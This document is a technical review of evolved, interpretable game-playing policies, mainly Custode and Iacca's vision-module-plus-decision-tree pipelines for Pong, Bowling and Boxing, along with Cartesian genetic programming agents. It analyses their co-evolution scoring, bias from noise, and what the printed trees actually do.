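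In MountainCar, BASIL's policy averaged −88.7, against −108.2 for a Deep Q-Network that Shahnazari and colleagues trained for comparison. In Acrobot, where a two-part pendulum has to swing its tip up to a target height, the averages were −75.1 and −94.2. These averages come from one typical run per task. The MountainCar score is better than any in Custode's comparison of published policies, where the best was −101.7, from one of his own trees. MountainCar varies only in where the car starts, so favourable starts can raise an average over a few episodes a lot.

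The printed rules are also longer than they need to be. The MountainCar policy has five rules with seven conditions, but the first rule accelerates right whenever the car is moving right, and the rest accelerate left in practically every other situation, so one test would do. In Acrobot, the second rule contains the same condition twice, and the third chooses the same action as the default that follows it. The penalty on conditions evidently wasn't strong enough to remove this clutter. To remove such leftovers after evolution, Custode runs the finished tree for 100 episodes, deletes the nodes that no episode reached, and merges any test whose two branches lead to the same action.

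### Trees with types

For images, Custode and Iacca (2022), in *Interpretable pipelines with evolutionarily optimized modules for reinforcement learning tasks*, gave the tree's leaves fixed actions instead of letting them learn during play. They also used genetic programming to alter the tree directly, rather than altering a list of numbers that encodes it.

Changing one number in the list can change what every later number does. In the list for the CartPole tree, changing only the 5 above the fifth row to a 6 turns the second test into a leaf, and every number after it fills a different gap. A list can also run out before the program is complete, in which case the candidate gets a fitness of −1,000. When mutation works on the tree itself, changing one branch doesn't affect the others.

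It could still produce nonsense, such as a test of whether the ball's height is less than "UP". *Strongly typed* genetic programming prevents this by giving every node a type and every slot a list of the types it accepts. There are four kinds of node:

- A *condition* has three slots, one for a comparison and two for what follows if the comparison is true or false. Each of these two takes a leaf or another condition.
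- A *comparison* has an operator, such as "less than", "equal to" or "greater than", and two slots for expressions.
- An *expression* is a constant, one of the coordinates, or an arithmetic operation on other expressions.
- A *leaf* is an action.

A small tree for Pong, written by hand for illustration, looks like this:

```
condition
  comparison:  y_ball < y_paddle
  if true:     UP
  if false:    condition
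                 comparison:  y_ball > y_paddle + 3
                 if true:     DOWN
                 if false:    STAY
```

Mutation may replace "y_paddle + 3" with "y_paddle" or "40", or replace the whole second condition with a leaf. It can't put an action where a number belongs, so every tree in every generation is a playable policy. That policy may well make little sense, though. The types treat rows and columns alike as numbers, so a test can compare the ball's height with the paddle's horizontal position.

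To keep the trees readable, the tree of conditions can be at most four levels deep, and each comparison can extend at most two levels below its operator. A single limit on total depth would let evolution use fewer levels of conditions and more complex comparisons, or vice versa. If the whole structure could go six levels below its top node, the first comparison alone could have 16 terms on each side. With the separate limit, each side has at most two terms, as in y_paddle + 3.

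A tree with few tests can still be unreadable. Custode reproduces a LunarLander tree by Dhebar and colleagues that has only four tests, but those tests involve products and negative powers of the rocket's position, velocity and leg contacts. It is hard to picture the region that such a test marks off. Custode and Iacca would rather add another level of simple tests, which a reader can follow one by one.

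### Fifty vision modules and fifty trees

*Cooperative co-evolution* splits a problem into parts, gives each part its own population, and scores members of different populations together. Custode and Iacca had used it before working with images, for tasks where an action is a number, such as how hard to accelerate. One population contained trees and the other sets of numbers for the trees to choose from. In a version of MountainCar with continuous acceleration, the best pair accelerated left when the car was moving left and accelerated right otherwise. BASIL's longer list amounts to the same rule.

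For images, the second population consists of vision modules. Each generation goes through the same steps:

1. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy for lists of real numbers, proposes 50 sets of kernels, and genetic programming supplies 50 trees.
2. The software joins every set of kernels to every tree, which makes 2,500 complete policies.
3. Each policy plays three episodes. The average score of kernels i with tree j is s(i, j).
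4. The fitness of a set of kernels is its best average with any tree, max over j of s(i, j). The fitness of a tree is its best average with any set of kernels, max over i of s(i, j).
5. Each algorithm uses its own 50 fitness values to produce its next 50 candidates.

The two algorithms exchange nothing except these scores. Genetic programming never receives a picture, and CMA-ES never receives a tree.

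CMA-ES treats the 150 weights of a vision module as one point in a space with 150 dimensions. It draws new points from a bell-shaped cloud:

x = m + σz, where z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance C

Here m is the centre of the cloud, σ its overall size and C its shape. After each generation, the algorithm ranks the points by fitness, and it needs only this ranking, not a gradient, to update the cloud. It moves the centre towards the better points and stretches the cloud in directions that have recently led to better fitness. It enlarges σ when successive moves point the same way and shrinks it when they do not.

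Custode and Iacca start the cloud at zero with σ = 0.1. This starting size shouldn't matter, since rescaling a kernel doesn't move its peak. The bigger concern is that CMA-ES probably learns the cloud's shape only in part, because C has 11,325 separate entries and a full run of 100 generations supplies only 5,000 points to estimate them from.

Genetic programming evolves the decision trees. It chooses each parent by drawing ten trees at random and taking the fittest. If it draws with replacement, about 65 percent of the parents come from the best five trees. Every child is a mutated copy of one parent, because the settings rule out crossover, in which two parents exchange branches. The best tree survives unchanged.

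The best vision module has no such protection. CMA-ES shifts its sampling distribution towards a good module and then draws 50 new ones, so a tree that depended on one particular module is paired only with similar ones in the next generation. In the earlier work on continuous actions, Custode preferred a different algorithm to CMA-ES because it converged sooner, which let the trees rely on actions that no longer changed much. For the kernels he chose CMA-ES because it is one of the most robust gradient-free optimisers.

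### The price of pairing everyone

The number of episodes in a run is the product of the two population sizes, the number of generations and the number of episodes per pair:

50 × 50 × 100 × 3 = 750,000

Each run had 70 processors for up to six hours, or about two seconds of processor time per episode if it completed every planned episode. The curves in Custode's thesis reach 100 generations for Pong but stop earlier for Bowling and Boxing, probably because time ran out. The experimenters limited Bowling episodes to 5,000 steps during evolution. Without that limit, Bowling would have been even slower, because a policy that never throws the ball could continue for 100,000 steps.

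The leaves no longer use Q-learning, probably because it would take too many episodes. In LunarLander, each tree had up to 1,000 episodes to learn. Giving 1,000 to each of the 250,000 pairs in an image run would take 250 million episodes. With fixed actions, there is nothing to learn during play, and Custode considers three episodes enough for a rough estimate of how good a pair is.

Half of the experiments ran without random frame-skipping, so the second and third episodes for each pair should be copies of the first. Running one episode per pair in those experiments would have reduced the number of episodes to 250,000.

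Custode and Iacca also saved time by looking for candidates that behave alike. Before each round of play, the software gives every vision module the same 100 images, taken from an episode at the start of the run, and records the coordinates. With two kernels, this makes a list of 400 numbers per module. The software also gives every tree the same 100 random sets of coordinates and records its actions. It writes each action as a row of zeros with a single 1, for example 0 1 0 0 for the second of four. Using the action numbers would make action 1 look closer to action 2 than to action 4, even though the numbering is arbitrary.

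The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups similar lists within each population. It links points that have enough neighbours within a distance ε, leaves isolated points ungrouped, and doesn't require the number of groups in advance. Only the isolated candidates and one representative of each group play. The other members receive their representative's fitness.

The threshold shrinks by a constant factor γ below 1, so after i generations it is

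ε_i = ε₀ γ^i

At first, when the candidates are mostly random, grouping them roughly saves many episodes. Later, the remaining differences are small but may decide which policy is better, and the tighter threshold means more candidates are scored on their own episodes. In the limit, only candidates with identical outputs share a score.

On average, Custode and Iacca saved 41 percent of the evaluations, with a standard deviation of 12 points. That would reduce 750,000 episodes to about 440,000. Because every module is paired with every tree, even modest grouping saves many evaluations. Evaluating only 38 of the 50 modules with 38 of the 50 trees leaves 1,444 of the 2,500 pairs, a saving of 42 percent.

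They calculated this saving from the number of pairs that full testing would have required. They did not compare final scores from evolution with and without clustering, and clustering could affect them. The 100 random coordinates cover the whole screen, including places that the ball and paddle never occupy together. If two trees choose different actions in just 1 percent of the possible coordinates, perhaps when the ball is about to reach the paddle, the chance that none of the 100 samples falls there is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. The trees would then look identical and share a score, although one might return the ball and the other miss it.

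DBSCAN can also chain candidates together. If A is close to B and B is close to C, all three may end up in one group even when A and C are far apart. Only neighbours within a cluster are sure to be similar, although Custode reasons that all members must be because the algorithm works by density. A wide threshold in the first generations makes long chains more likely, at a stage when an unusual candidate might be worth testing separately.

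### Why the best pairing counts

In preliminary experiments, evolution stagnated when Custode and Iacca scored each candidate by its average over all 50 partners, although they acknowledge that this seems fairer. They suspect that averaging favours candidates that do moderately badly with every partner over those that do very well with one and fail with the rest.

In Pong, for example, suppose one set of kernels wins 21–0 with a single tree and loses 0–21 with the other 49, for a mean score of −20.2. Another set scores −15 with every tree, so it has a higher mean even though it never plays well. Selecting by the mean would discard the first set, despite its perfect score with one of the trees.

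Such specialists are to be expected, because the two modules have to use the same order for the objects. The first kernel could find either the ball or the paddle. A tree that evolved with the ball first will move the wrong way when it receives the paddle first, even if both kernels work perfectly. If half of the good vision modules used one order and half the other, using the mean would lower the scores of all of them.

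Older research on co-evolution supports this. According to *Design Mining Interacting Wind Turbines* (2014), an experiment from 2001 found that scoring by the best of several collaborations worked significantly better than scoring by the worst or the average. Scoring by the mean can still work. *Designing morphologies of soft medical devices using cooperative neuro coevolution* (2025) used it with four ways of choosing partners, one of which produced steady improvement while the others stalled or fluctuated. Custode and Iacca's method for continuous actions also used the mean and solved both test tasks in all ten runs, but most trees were paired with only one partner per generation, so the mean was usually a single score.

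Scoring each set of kernels by its best partner tree can leave CMA-ES unable to rank the sets early on. If the best-scoring tree ignores its inputs and always chooses the same action, it gets the same score with every set of kernels in a game without randomness. The sets then all have the same fitness until some tree uses coordinates well enough to score higher.

It also weakens a benefit that Custode expects from evolving the parts together, which is that trees will become robust to errors in the coordinates. A tree has to cope with the errors of its best partner, but it isn't penalized for failing with the other 49.

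### How much luck adds

The more serious drawback appears when the game is random. A candidate's fitness is then the highest of 50 noisy averages, which is likely to be inflated by luck. The estimate of this effect below is a new calculation and doesn't appear in Custode and Iacca's work.

Assume that a vision module would do equally well with all 50 trees in the long run, that the scores of single episodes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that all episodes are independent. The average of three episodes has a standard deviation of σ/√3 = 0.58σ. The largest of 50 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.25 on average. The expected fitness therefore exceeds the true average score by

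2.25 × 0.58σ ≈ 1.3σ

If scores in single games of Pong had a standard deviation of 5 points, a module would look about 6.5 points better than it is. The best of all 2,500 pairs would look about 10 points (2σ) better than it is.

Under the same assumptions about noise, a candidate's expected fitness can exceed its true average with its best partner by at most 1.3σ. The excess is smaller when the partners differ in quality, and it disappears when one partner is so much better that it always gives the highest score. The excess should therefore grow as evolution converges and the trees become alike. Clustering lowers the maximum slightly, to about 1.2σ with 38 partners instead of 50. Pong scores can't exceed 21, so they aren't exactly normal, and luck can add little to the score of a policy that nearly always wins.

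An error that raised every fitness by the same amount would do no harm, since both algorithms use only the ranking. But luck raises the best score of an erratic policy more than that of a consistent one, so selection by the best pairing favours erratic policies. Suppose one module scores 10 in every game and another averages 5 with a standard deviation of 8. With 50 equally good partners, the second has an expected fitness of 5 + 1.3 × 8 = 15.4, higher than the first's 10. The best pairing is also a noisier measure in general. For equally good partners, the best of 50 averages has a standard deviation of about 0.27σ from one evaluation to the next, compared with 0.08σ for the mean of all 150 episodes.

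Custode had seen something similar in CartPole. When evolution alone chose the actions for trees with one input per test, the winners of all ten runs had perfect training scores of 500 but averaged only 471 on new episodes, which he likened to overfitting. In the thesis chapter on teams of agents, he rejects taking the maximum over a tree's episodes because it gives too much weight to "spurious good performance". The image pipelines average over episodes and then take the maximum over partners, but three episodes are too few to average out much of the luck.

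Researchers have long known about the tension. *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity* (2017) put each agent in several random teams, since a bad agent is unlikely to land among good teammates every time. *A Sensitivity Analysis of a Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithm Biased for Optimization* (Panait, Wiegand and Luke) studied a compromise that shifts scores towards what a candidate could achieve with an ideal partner. It found that the method was quite sensitive to the problem when the experimenter fixed the size of the shift in advance. *Cooperative Coevolution versus Monolithic Evolutionary Search for Semi-Supervised Tabular Classification* (2026) still scores each candidate by its best pairing, but it tries only the current best partner and a few random ones, and it tests each pair on repeated samples of the data.

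More episodes per pair would help in Atari too, but would take more computation. The figures below use the same assumptions as before and leave out clustering.

| Episodes per pair | Excess from taking the best of 50 | Episodes per run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.30σ | 750,000 |
| 10 | 0.71σ | 2,500,000 |
| 30 | 0.41σ | 7,500,000 |

It would take less computation to use the three episodes only to find each candidate's best partner, then have that pair play 30 new episodes and use the average score as the fitness. Each generation has at most 100 such pairs, so this adds up to 3,000 episodes to the usual 7,500. The new average has no upward bias because it excludes the lucky episodes used to choose the partner, and specialists keep their advantage.

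Custode and Iacca left handling noise to future work, suggesting methods from noisy evolutionary optimisation or trees with fuzzy or probabilistic tests. They did test the finished pipelines on 100 new episodes each, so their published scores aren't inflated by selection for lucky episodes. However, this retesting can't recover steadier policies that evolution discarded earlier because luckier ones scored higher.

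## Results on Pong, Bowling and Boxing, and what the evolved trees do

Custode and Iacca evolved pipelines for Pong, Bowling and Boxing in two settings. In the first, the policy chose an action on every frame and the game had no randomness. In the second, each action lasted two, three or four frames, chosen at random. They ran evolution five times for each game and setting, then played the best pipeline from each of the thirty runs for another 100 episodes.

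| Game | Without frame-skipping | With random frame-skipping | Best black-box score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.00 ± 0.00 (best 21.00) | −6.97 ± 8.49 (best 7.42) | 21 |
| Bowling | 220.20 ± 18.00 (best 240.00) | 189.68 ± 5.06 (best 196.53) | 260 |
| Boxing | 92.78 ± 3.09 (best 98.00) | 48.59 ± 19.05 (best 75.37) | 100 |

Each mean covers five pipelines, and the number after ± is the standard deviation across them. The last column gives the highest scores that Custode and Iacca quote from other papers for uninterpretable methods.

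With frame-skipping, the Pong pipelines lost by about seven points on average. The Boxing pipelines, scored on points landed minus points taken, still won comfortably. Custode and Iacca call their results with frame-skipping unsatisfactory, which is fair for Pong but harsh for Bowling. *Analyzing Interpretable Visual Control Policy Search and Synthesis* (Berghegger, De La Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses average human scores of 14.6 in Pong and 160.7 in Bowling for comparison.

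Each setting has only five runs, which the paper justifies with a 95 percent confidence interval extending 2.78σ/√5, or about 1.24 standard deviations, to either side of the mean. With frame-skipping, the interval runs from −17.5 to 3.6 in Pong and from 24.9 to 72.2 in Boxing. The intervals for the two settings don't overlap in any game, though in Bowling one ends at 196.0 and the other begins at 197.9. The drop is therefore probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

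The paper describes the 100 test episodes as unseen. That is true with frame-skipping, but without it there is nothing to make one game differ from the next, and the scores bear this out. The best pipelines averaged exactly 21, 240 and 98. A hundred different games of Bowling would rarely average a whole number, and none of the best averages with frame-skipping is whole. These pipelines apparently played one game a hundred times, and it was essentially the game on which evolution had selected them. (Boxing is less tidy. Five whole numbers can't average 92.78, so at least one Boxing pipeline must have played games that differed, for a reason the paper doesn't give.)

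### A Pong policy that does not follow the ball

For each game, Custode and Iacca print the best tree that evolved without frame-skipping. In Pong, one kernel finds the agent's paddle and the other finds the ball. The tree has three tests:

```
if y_paddle < 53.9:
    if y_ball < x_paddle:   DOWN
    otherwise:              stay
otherwise:
    if y_ball < 87.4:       UP
    otherwise:              stay
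```

Rows run from 0 at the top to 91 at the bottom, so the first test checks whether the paddle is in the upper part of the screen. The second test oddly compares the ball's vertical position with the paddle's horizontal one. The paddle only moves up and down, and Custode notes that its horizontal coordinate is always 82. The test is therefore equivalent to y_ball < 82, which is true unless the ball is in the bottom ten rows. The third test is true unless the ball is in the bottom four.

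A few sample positions show how the policy plays. The last column gives the move of a policy that simply follows the ball.

| Paddle row | Ball row | Path through the tree | Action | Following the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 30 < 53.9, then 10 < 82 | down | up |
| 30 | 60 | 30 < 53.9, then 60 < 82 | down | down |
| 70 | 60 | 70 ≥ 53.9, then 60 < 87.4 | up | up |
| 70 | 80 | 70 ≥ 53.9, then 80 < 87.4 | up | down |
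| 30 | 85 | 30 < 53.9, then 85 ≥ 82 | stay | down |
| 70 | 90 | 70 ≥ 53.9, then 90 ≥ 87.4 | stay | down |

In the first and fourth rows, the paddle moves away from the ball. While the ball is above row 82, its position makes no difference. The paddle moves down from row 53 or higher and up from row 54 or lower, so it hovers around row 54, slightly below the middle of the screen. A ball near the bottom can only make the paddle pause. Some of those pauses may not come from the ball, since the kernel must return a position even when no ball is on the screen.

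The paddle won every point even though it stays near the middle, where it should miss most shots from an opponent that varies them. The most likely explanation is that the pipeline found a single winning exchange and repeated it 21 times. This is an inference from the printed tree, and Custode and Iacca don't report it.

The tree has no memory, and the software crops the score out of the image the vision module receives. If the ball, the paddles and the rest of the game's state return to an earlier arrangement, the tree will make the same choices and the game will respond in the same way. Once an exchange ends in a point and leads back to its own starting position, it will repeat for the rest of the match. Evolution tests many pipelines, and it needs to find only one whose hovering paddle happens to hit the first ball at an angle the opponent can't return. The repeated "kill shot" that Danesh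 and colleagues found worked in much the same way.

The zero variance is consistent with this explanation but is only weak evidence for it, because a policy that tracked the ball skilfully would also get the same score every time in a game that never varies. All five runs reached 21, which shows that evolution finds winning policies easily in this setting. The paper prints only one Pong tree, so the other four may work differently.

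Replaying the recorded button presses with the screen switched off would not settle the matter either. In a deterministic game, the replay would score 21 whatever the original policy had been doing. Three other experiments would be more informative:

- Record the ball's path during each of the 21 points. If the paths coincide, the exchange repeats. This is the most direct test.
- Replace the ball's coordinate with a constant, such as row 40, and play again. If the score stays at 21, the policy never needed to see the ball. If it falls, the pauses near the bottom wall matter, perhaps because they set the timing of the shot.
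- Play the finished pipeline, without evolving it again, with sticky actions. A policy that returns the ball by skill should lose little, since the usual 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action delays a new action by only a third of a frame on average. A precisely timed routine would fall apart. If it involves 20 changes of direction, all of them take effect on time in only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, of attempts.

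The score of −6.97 cannot replace the third experiment, because it comes from other pipelines that evolved with frame-skipping from the start. Earlier results suggest what the experiment might find. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), whose results Machado and colleagues reproduce, tested evolved neural networks on 61 Atari games under several mild forms of randomness. Networks that had evolved without randomness did much worse once it was added. Those that had evolved with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but held up better in the randomized ones.

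The tree is still readable, and three lines are enough to show that the paddle does not follow the ball. Nobody could have learned this from the score of 21 or from the weights of a Deep Q-Network. But a reader only notices the problem by trying some positions and asking whether the moves make sense. Custode explains each test of the tree correctly but doesn't mention that the paddle ignores the ball for most of its flight.

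### The Bowling tree and its throw test

In Bowling, the agent moves a bowler up and down the lane, throws the ball and can steer it as it rolls. A game has ten rounds, with extra points for strikes and spares. One kernel finds the bowler and the other finds the ball, and the best tree has two tests:

```
if y_bowler > 48.5:           UP
otherwise:
    if x_bowler > x_ball:     DOWN
    otherwise:                THROW
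```

Custode describes a policy with three stages. If the bowler is too low on the screen, he walks up until he reaches row 48. A second test then checks whether he still has the ball, and if so, he throws it. Once the ball is rolling, the policy presses DOWN to bend its path. This is a sensible way to bowl and could well score 240.

However, the printed test does not match this explanation. Custode writes that the ball is behind the bowler before the throw. The bowler stands on the left and the pins are on the right, so "behind" means further left. Suppose the bowler is at column 20 and row 45, with the ball behind him at column 15. Then 20 > 15 is true and the tree selects DOWN, not THROW. He walks down past row 48, the first test moves him back up, and the cycle repeats without a throw. If the ball is already rolling at column 60, the second test is false and the tree selects THROW, even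 though the ball has been thrown.

A policy that behaved like this would score nothing, so part of the printed account must be wrong. The labels of the two objects or the direction of the comparison could be reversed, or the kernel labelled "ball" might respond to something in front of the bowler while he is holding the ball. The start of the game also points to an error. According to the Farama Foundation, Bowling stays frozen until the player presses the fire button. A tree without memory always gives the same action for the same picture, so unless other software pressed the button, the tree must choose THROW in the opening frame. The coordinate labelled "bowler" therefore can't be to the right of the one labelled "ball" in that frame.

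The thesis repeats both the tree and the explanation from the 2022 work. A reader could easily accept both, because the described strategy is reasonable and the tree is short. Checking the tree against a few positions takes a minute, but finding out which part is wrong requires running the pipeline and marking the two coordinates on the frames.

Frame-skipping lowered scores least in Bowling, where the mean was 14 percent lower than without it. This may be because a bowler can wait before throwing, while a Pong player has to respond when the ball arrives. The five pipelines in each setting also had fairly similar scores, which suggests that several ways of throwing work about equally well.

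### Boxing with two buttons

Boxing shows two fighters from above, and a hit earns one or two points depending on the distance between them. The agent's best policy has a single test:

```
if y_player < y_opponent:    PUNCH
otherwise:                   UP
```

In Boxing, the first coordinate comes from a kernel that finds the player's fist, and the second from one that finds the opponent's right arm. If the fist is at row 40 and the arm at row 55, the player is higher up and punches. If the fist is at row 60 and the arm at row 45, the player moves up. The pipeline averaged 98 out of 100.

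Custode infers that the opponent must be coming to the player, because the player never chooses to move left, right or down. This is a good inference, since a boxer who can only punch or go up could not score nearly a hundred points against an opponent who kept away. The tree doesn't check whether the opponent is within reach, though Custode describes the strategy as punching whenever he is. It ignores both horizontal coordinates, and it punches at an opponent 50 rows below just as it does at one right beside the player. Since the player only ever moves up, the player may well end up against the top of the ring, above the opponent nearly all the time, and the policy would then punch almost constantly.

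The coordinate names are less reliable in Boxing than in Pong. The player's kernel sometimes lands on the opponent, and the test then compares two parts of the same boxer. Suppose the player is at row 60, the opponent's arm is at row 45, and the player's kernel lands on the opponent at row 43. If the names were accurate, the tree would choose UP, because 60 is not less than 45, but it compares 43 with 45 and chooses PUNCH. Even someone who understood the tree and was watching the game would predict the wrong action in such frames.

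Custode expected trees to evolve to tolerate the vision module's errors, and he takes the pipelines' good scores with noisy coordinates as confirmation. The evidence doesn't really support this. Without randomness, a kernel makes the same mistakes at the same moments in every game, and a tree can come to depend on them as easily as on correct positions. Evolution would even favour a mistake that happened to trigger a useful punch. A test of tolerance would need errors that vary between games. They vary more with frame-skipping, and the mean Boxing score under that condition fell from 92.78 to 48.59.

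### What could have caused the drop

With frame-skipping, an action lasts three frames on average, so the policy makes about 20 decisions a second instead of 60 and can't correct an action until the skip is over. This could matter for the Pong policy even without any randomness. A paddle that can reverse on every frame can stay within a narrow band, but one that has to keep moving for several frames will overshoot row 54 by more each time.

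The second change is randomness. During play, it disrupts routines that depend on exact timing. It also makes scores noisy during evolution, so taking each candidate's best pairing favours lucky candidates. The experiment doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

Custode's pipelines work from single frames, so they have no estimate of speed with or without a random skip. His point that a random skip makes speeds hard to estimate therefore can't explain their drop in performance.

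Settings in the Farama Foundation's documentation would be enough to separate the decision rate from the randomness:

| | A decision on every frame | A decision every four frames |
|---|---|---|
| No randomness | PongNoFrameskip-v4 | PongDeterministic-v4 |
| 25% sticky actions | PongNoFrameskip-v0 | ALE/Pong-v5 |

Slower decisions would explain scores that fell mainly from left to right, and randomness would explain scores that fell mainly from top to bottom. Custode and Iacca tested the top left cell and a random skip that is not in the table. Testing pipelines under another cell's conditions without evolving them again would also separate how hard it is to play a game with randomness from how hard it is to select good candidates in one.

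It would also help to see the trees that evolved with frame-skipping. Custode and Iacca leave them out because they scored worse, but they might be more interesting than the published ones, since a Pong policy can't rely on repeating a single exchange when the game is random. The best of the five pipelines averaged only 7.42, which is surprising because following the ball takes only one test, well within the limit on tree size. Perhaps the kernels failed to detect the ball too often, or evolution never paired a good kernel with the right tree. A simple experiment would be to keep the published Pong kernels, replace their tree with a handwritten rule that follows the ball, and play with frame-skipping. The search for trees would be at fault if the rule did well, and the vision module if it did badly.

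This kind of repair is one advantage of splitting the policy into modules. Custode and Iacca suggest that transparency could let someone adapt their pipelines to frame-skipping, but they don't try it.

### Simplified trees and unequal comparisons

Custode and Iacca simplified the evolved trees by hand before printing them, deleting every test that always gave the same result to make the trees easier to read. This does no harm if a test could never give another result, such as a comparison between two constants. But if they chose these tests by watching the pipeline play, the deleted tests may matter in situations that never came up, and a game without randomness only ever goes through one sequence of situations. The simplified tree would play that game exactly as the original does, but might behave differently in another. The original tree is therefore the safer choice for repeating the experiments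 with sticky actions.

They also made Boxing easier by reducing the 18 available actions to six, leaving out diagonal moves and punches combined with movement. The final policy uses only two actions, so the reduction didn't limit how well it could play, but it did make that policy easier to find. If a tree with one test gets its two leaves at random, the chance of PUNCH and UP in the right places is 1 in 36 with six actions and 1 in 324 with 18. The difference would be smaller if some of the combined actions worked just as well. Choosing the six required some knowledge of the game. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari* (2019) avoids such choices by giving its agents all 18 actions in every game, and it also uses sticky actions.

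The comparison with black-box methods is uneven. Custode and Iacca point out that the papers they cite report results only with frame-skipping, but the pipelines' good scores come from games without it, so the claim of "comparable results" in their abstract rests on different tasks. The type of frame-skipping may also differ, since the original Deep Q-Network used a fixed and therefore predictable skip. The scoring, however, puts the pipelines at a disadvantage, because their figures are means over five runs, while each black-box figure is the best score from any of several papers.

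High scores in deterministic games may not demonstrate much ability, whichever method produces them. Machado and colleagues mention an earlier test in which the Brute, which memorises button presses, beat the best learning method of its time in 45 of 55 Atari games. The fixed action lists of Danesh and colleagues also did at least as well as the evolved pipelines in Pong and Boxing. The lists did far worse in Bowling, so the pipelines' score of 220 there is more impressive, although replaying the best pipeline's button presses would presumably score 240 as well.

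For Pong and Boxing, the scores without frame-skipping are weak evidence that small trees can play from images as well as networks do. The scores with frame-skipping are the better test, and on that test the pipelines do clearly worse than the networks.

### Proposed remedies and later attempts

Custode and Iacca suggest two ways to handle the randomness. The first is to use methods from evolutionary optimisation under noise, which would compare candidates more reliably. This could help if the main problem is that pipelines survive by luck, but each tree would still have only the information in its four coordinates.

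The second is to use fuzzy or probabilistic decision trees. In the printed Pong tree, a paddle at row 53 goes down and one at row 54 goes up, so an error of a single row can reverse the action. A fuzzy test would treat a paddle near the cutoff as partly above it and partly below it, and combine the two branches in proportion. A probabilistic tree would use those proportions as the chances of taking each branch. Either would respond more smoothly to noisy coordinates, but a reader could no longer follow a single path from the first test to an action. Custode and Iacca describe earlier trees with soft tests as having low interpretability, and note that those trees lost a lot of performance when their developers converted them to hard tests.

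Both ideas were still future work in Custode's thesis a year later, and nobody appears to have published a fuzzy or probabilistic version of the pipeline since. Berghegger and colleagues address the same weakness with a different design. They evolve policies as computer programs and expose each candidate to several representative conditions during evolution, to avoid policies that score well by exploiting one condition but fail when conditions change. They found that such policies are strong local optima that attract the search. The hovering paddle looks like an example.

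Their policies averaged 19.47 in Pong, with a best score of 21, and 172.2 in Bowling, with a best of 223. The 2022 pipelines with frame-skipping averaged far less in Pong (−6.97) and slightly more in Bowling (189.68). The comparison is rough because Berghegger and colleagues don't give the settings for frame-skipping or sticky actions in their summary of these results.

*Evolving Linear Controllers from YoLo State Capture*, a master's thesis from Dalhousie University, is closer to the original division of labour. An object detector turns the camera image into a few physical quantities, and a genetic algorithm evolves a linear controller, a weighted sum of those quantities, with fewer than 50 parameters. The method changes the random seeds during evolution so that candidates don't adapt to particular starting positions. It succeeded consistently on classic control tasks with discrete actions,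 such as CartPole, but the thesis includes no Atari games. Even with changing seeds, the controllers were good at large movements but could not bring an object to a complete standstill, because the detector's errors hid the last small movements.

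## Evolved and machine-written programs that act on pixels

Custode and Iacca's pipelines pass four numbers from a vision module to a tree. Another approach drops that division and searches for a single program that takes in the whole image and returns an action. Such a program can do arithmetic on entire images, reuse intermediate results and keep a memory of earlier frames. But nobody has decided in advance what any intermediate result represents, so a reader has to work that out as well.

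### Forty nodes

Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, evolved programs of this kind for 61 games. They used *Cartesian genetic programming*, which represents a program as a numbered row of nodes. The first three nodes hold the red, green and blue layers of the screen. Each of the 40 nodes after them applies a function to the values of one or two other nodes. Two of its four evolved numbers determine where its inputs come from, a third picks the function, and the fourth is a constant that scales the result and that some functions also use. Each possible action also has an evolved number, which points to a node. The agent takes the action whose node has the highest value, using the average if a node holds a matrix.

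Suppose FIRE points directly to the red layer and LEFT points to a node that always outputs 0.3. The agent then fires whenever the average red value is above 0.3 and otherwise moves left, and the other 39 nodes have no effect. Most nodes in an evolved program are inactive like this. They still help the search, because mutations can accumulate in them harmlessly until a new connection brings them into use.

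The functions include arithmetic, comparisons, statistics such as the mean and standard deviation, and list operations such as cutting off part of a matrix. Each accepts both single numbers (scalars) and matrices. For example, the standard deviation function returns a scalar unchanged, because the standard deviation of a single number isn't meaningful. Evolution can therefore connect any node to any other and still get a program that runs. None of the listed functions returns the position of the brightest point, which is mainly what Custode and Iacca's vision module does. A program can easily measure the brightness of a fixed part of the screen, but it would need several such measurements to follow a ball.

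The search starts with one random program. In each generation, it makes nine mutated copies of the current program. Each copy gets new random values for 16 of the 160 numbers that describe the nodes and for 60 percent of the action pointers. A copy that scores at least as well as the parent replaces it. The search stops after 10,000 evaluations, or about 1,100 generations, far fewer than the 750,000 episodes planned for a run of the pipelines. Wilson and colleagues tuned most of these settings on nine games, including Pong, Boxing and Kung-Fu Master.

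The games used sticky actions with the standard 25 percent probability, although Wilson and colleagues call this frame-skipping. When scores vary by chance, a program that gets lucky once can keep its place over better ones. Cofala, Elend and Kramer (2020), in *Tournament Selection Improves Cartesian Genetic Programming for Atari Games*, proposed evaluating the best programs repeatedly, which reduces this problem.

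### Firing from the corner

The scores vary widely between games. The table gives averages over five evolutionary runs next to the best of five deep learning methods from 2015 and 2016.

| Game | Evolved programs | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| Kung-Fu Master | 57,400 | 40,835 |
| Centipede | 24,708 | 4,881 |
| Pong | 20 | 19.1 |
| Boxing | 38.4 | 77.3 |
| Breakout | 13.2 | 766.8 |

In Centipede, the player shoots at a creature descending the screen. Wilson and colleagues print a program from early in evolution that always chooses to move down and left while firing. All the other actions point to nodes that are empty or always zero. The player slides into the bottom left corner, where few enemies come, and fires for the rest of the game. This gets a high score without using any pixels. Programs from later generations use the screen to dodge, but most return to the corner once the enemy has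 passed.

The best program for Kung-Fu Master does little more than alternate between a crouching punch and a sideways step. It usually chooses the punch because of the average value of one colour layer. A professional human tester scored 22,736 in this game, well under half the programs' average. One of the researchers copied the crouching punch by hand and scored higher than when playing normally.

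Sticky actions might well make the Pong tree that mostly ignores the ball fail, but they can't expose a policy that always takes the same action, because repeating the previous action changes nothing. The Centipede program would therefore score the same with or without them. To detect that it ignores the screen, one has to blank the screen and see whether the score falls, or read the program.

Policies like this are common. Wilson and colleagues recount that Hausknecht and colleagues had earlier evolved neural networks for the same 61 games, using several kinds of input. Networks given raw pixels scored best in five games, and networks given fixed random noise scored best in seven.

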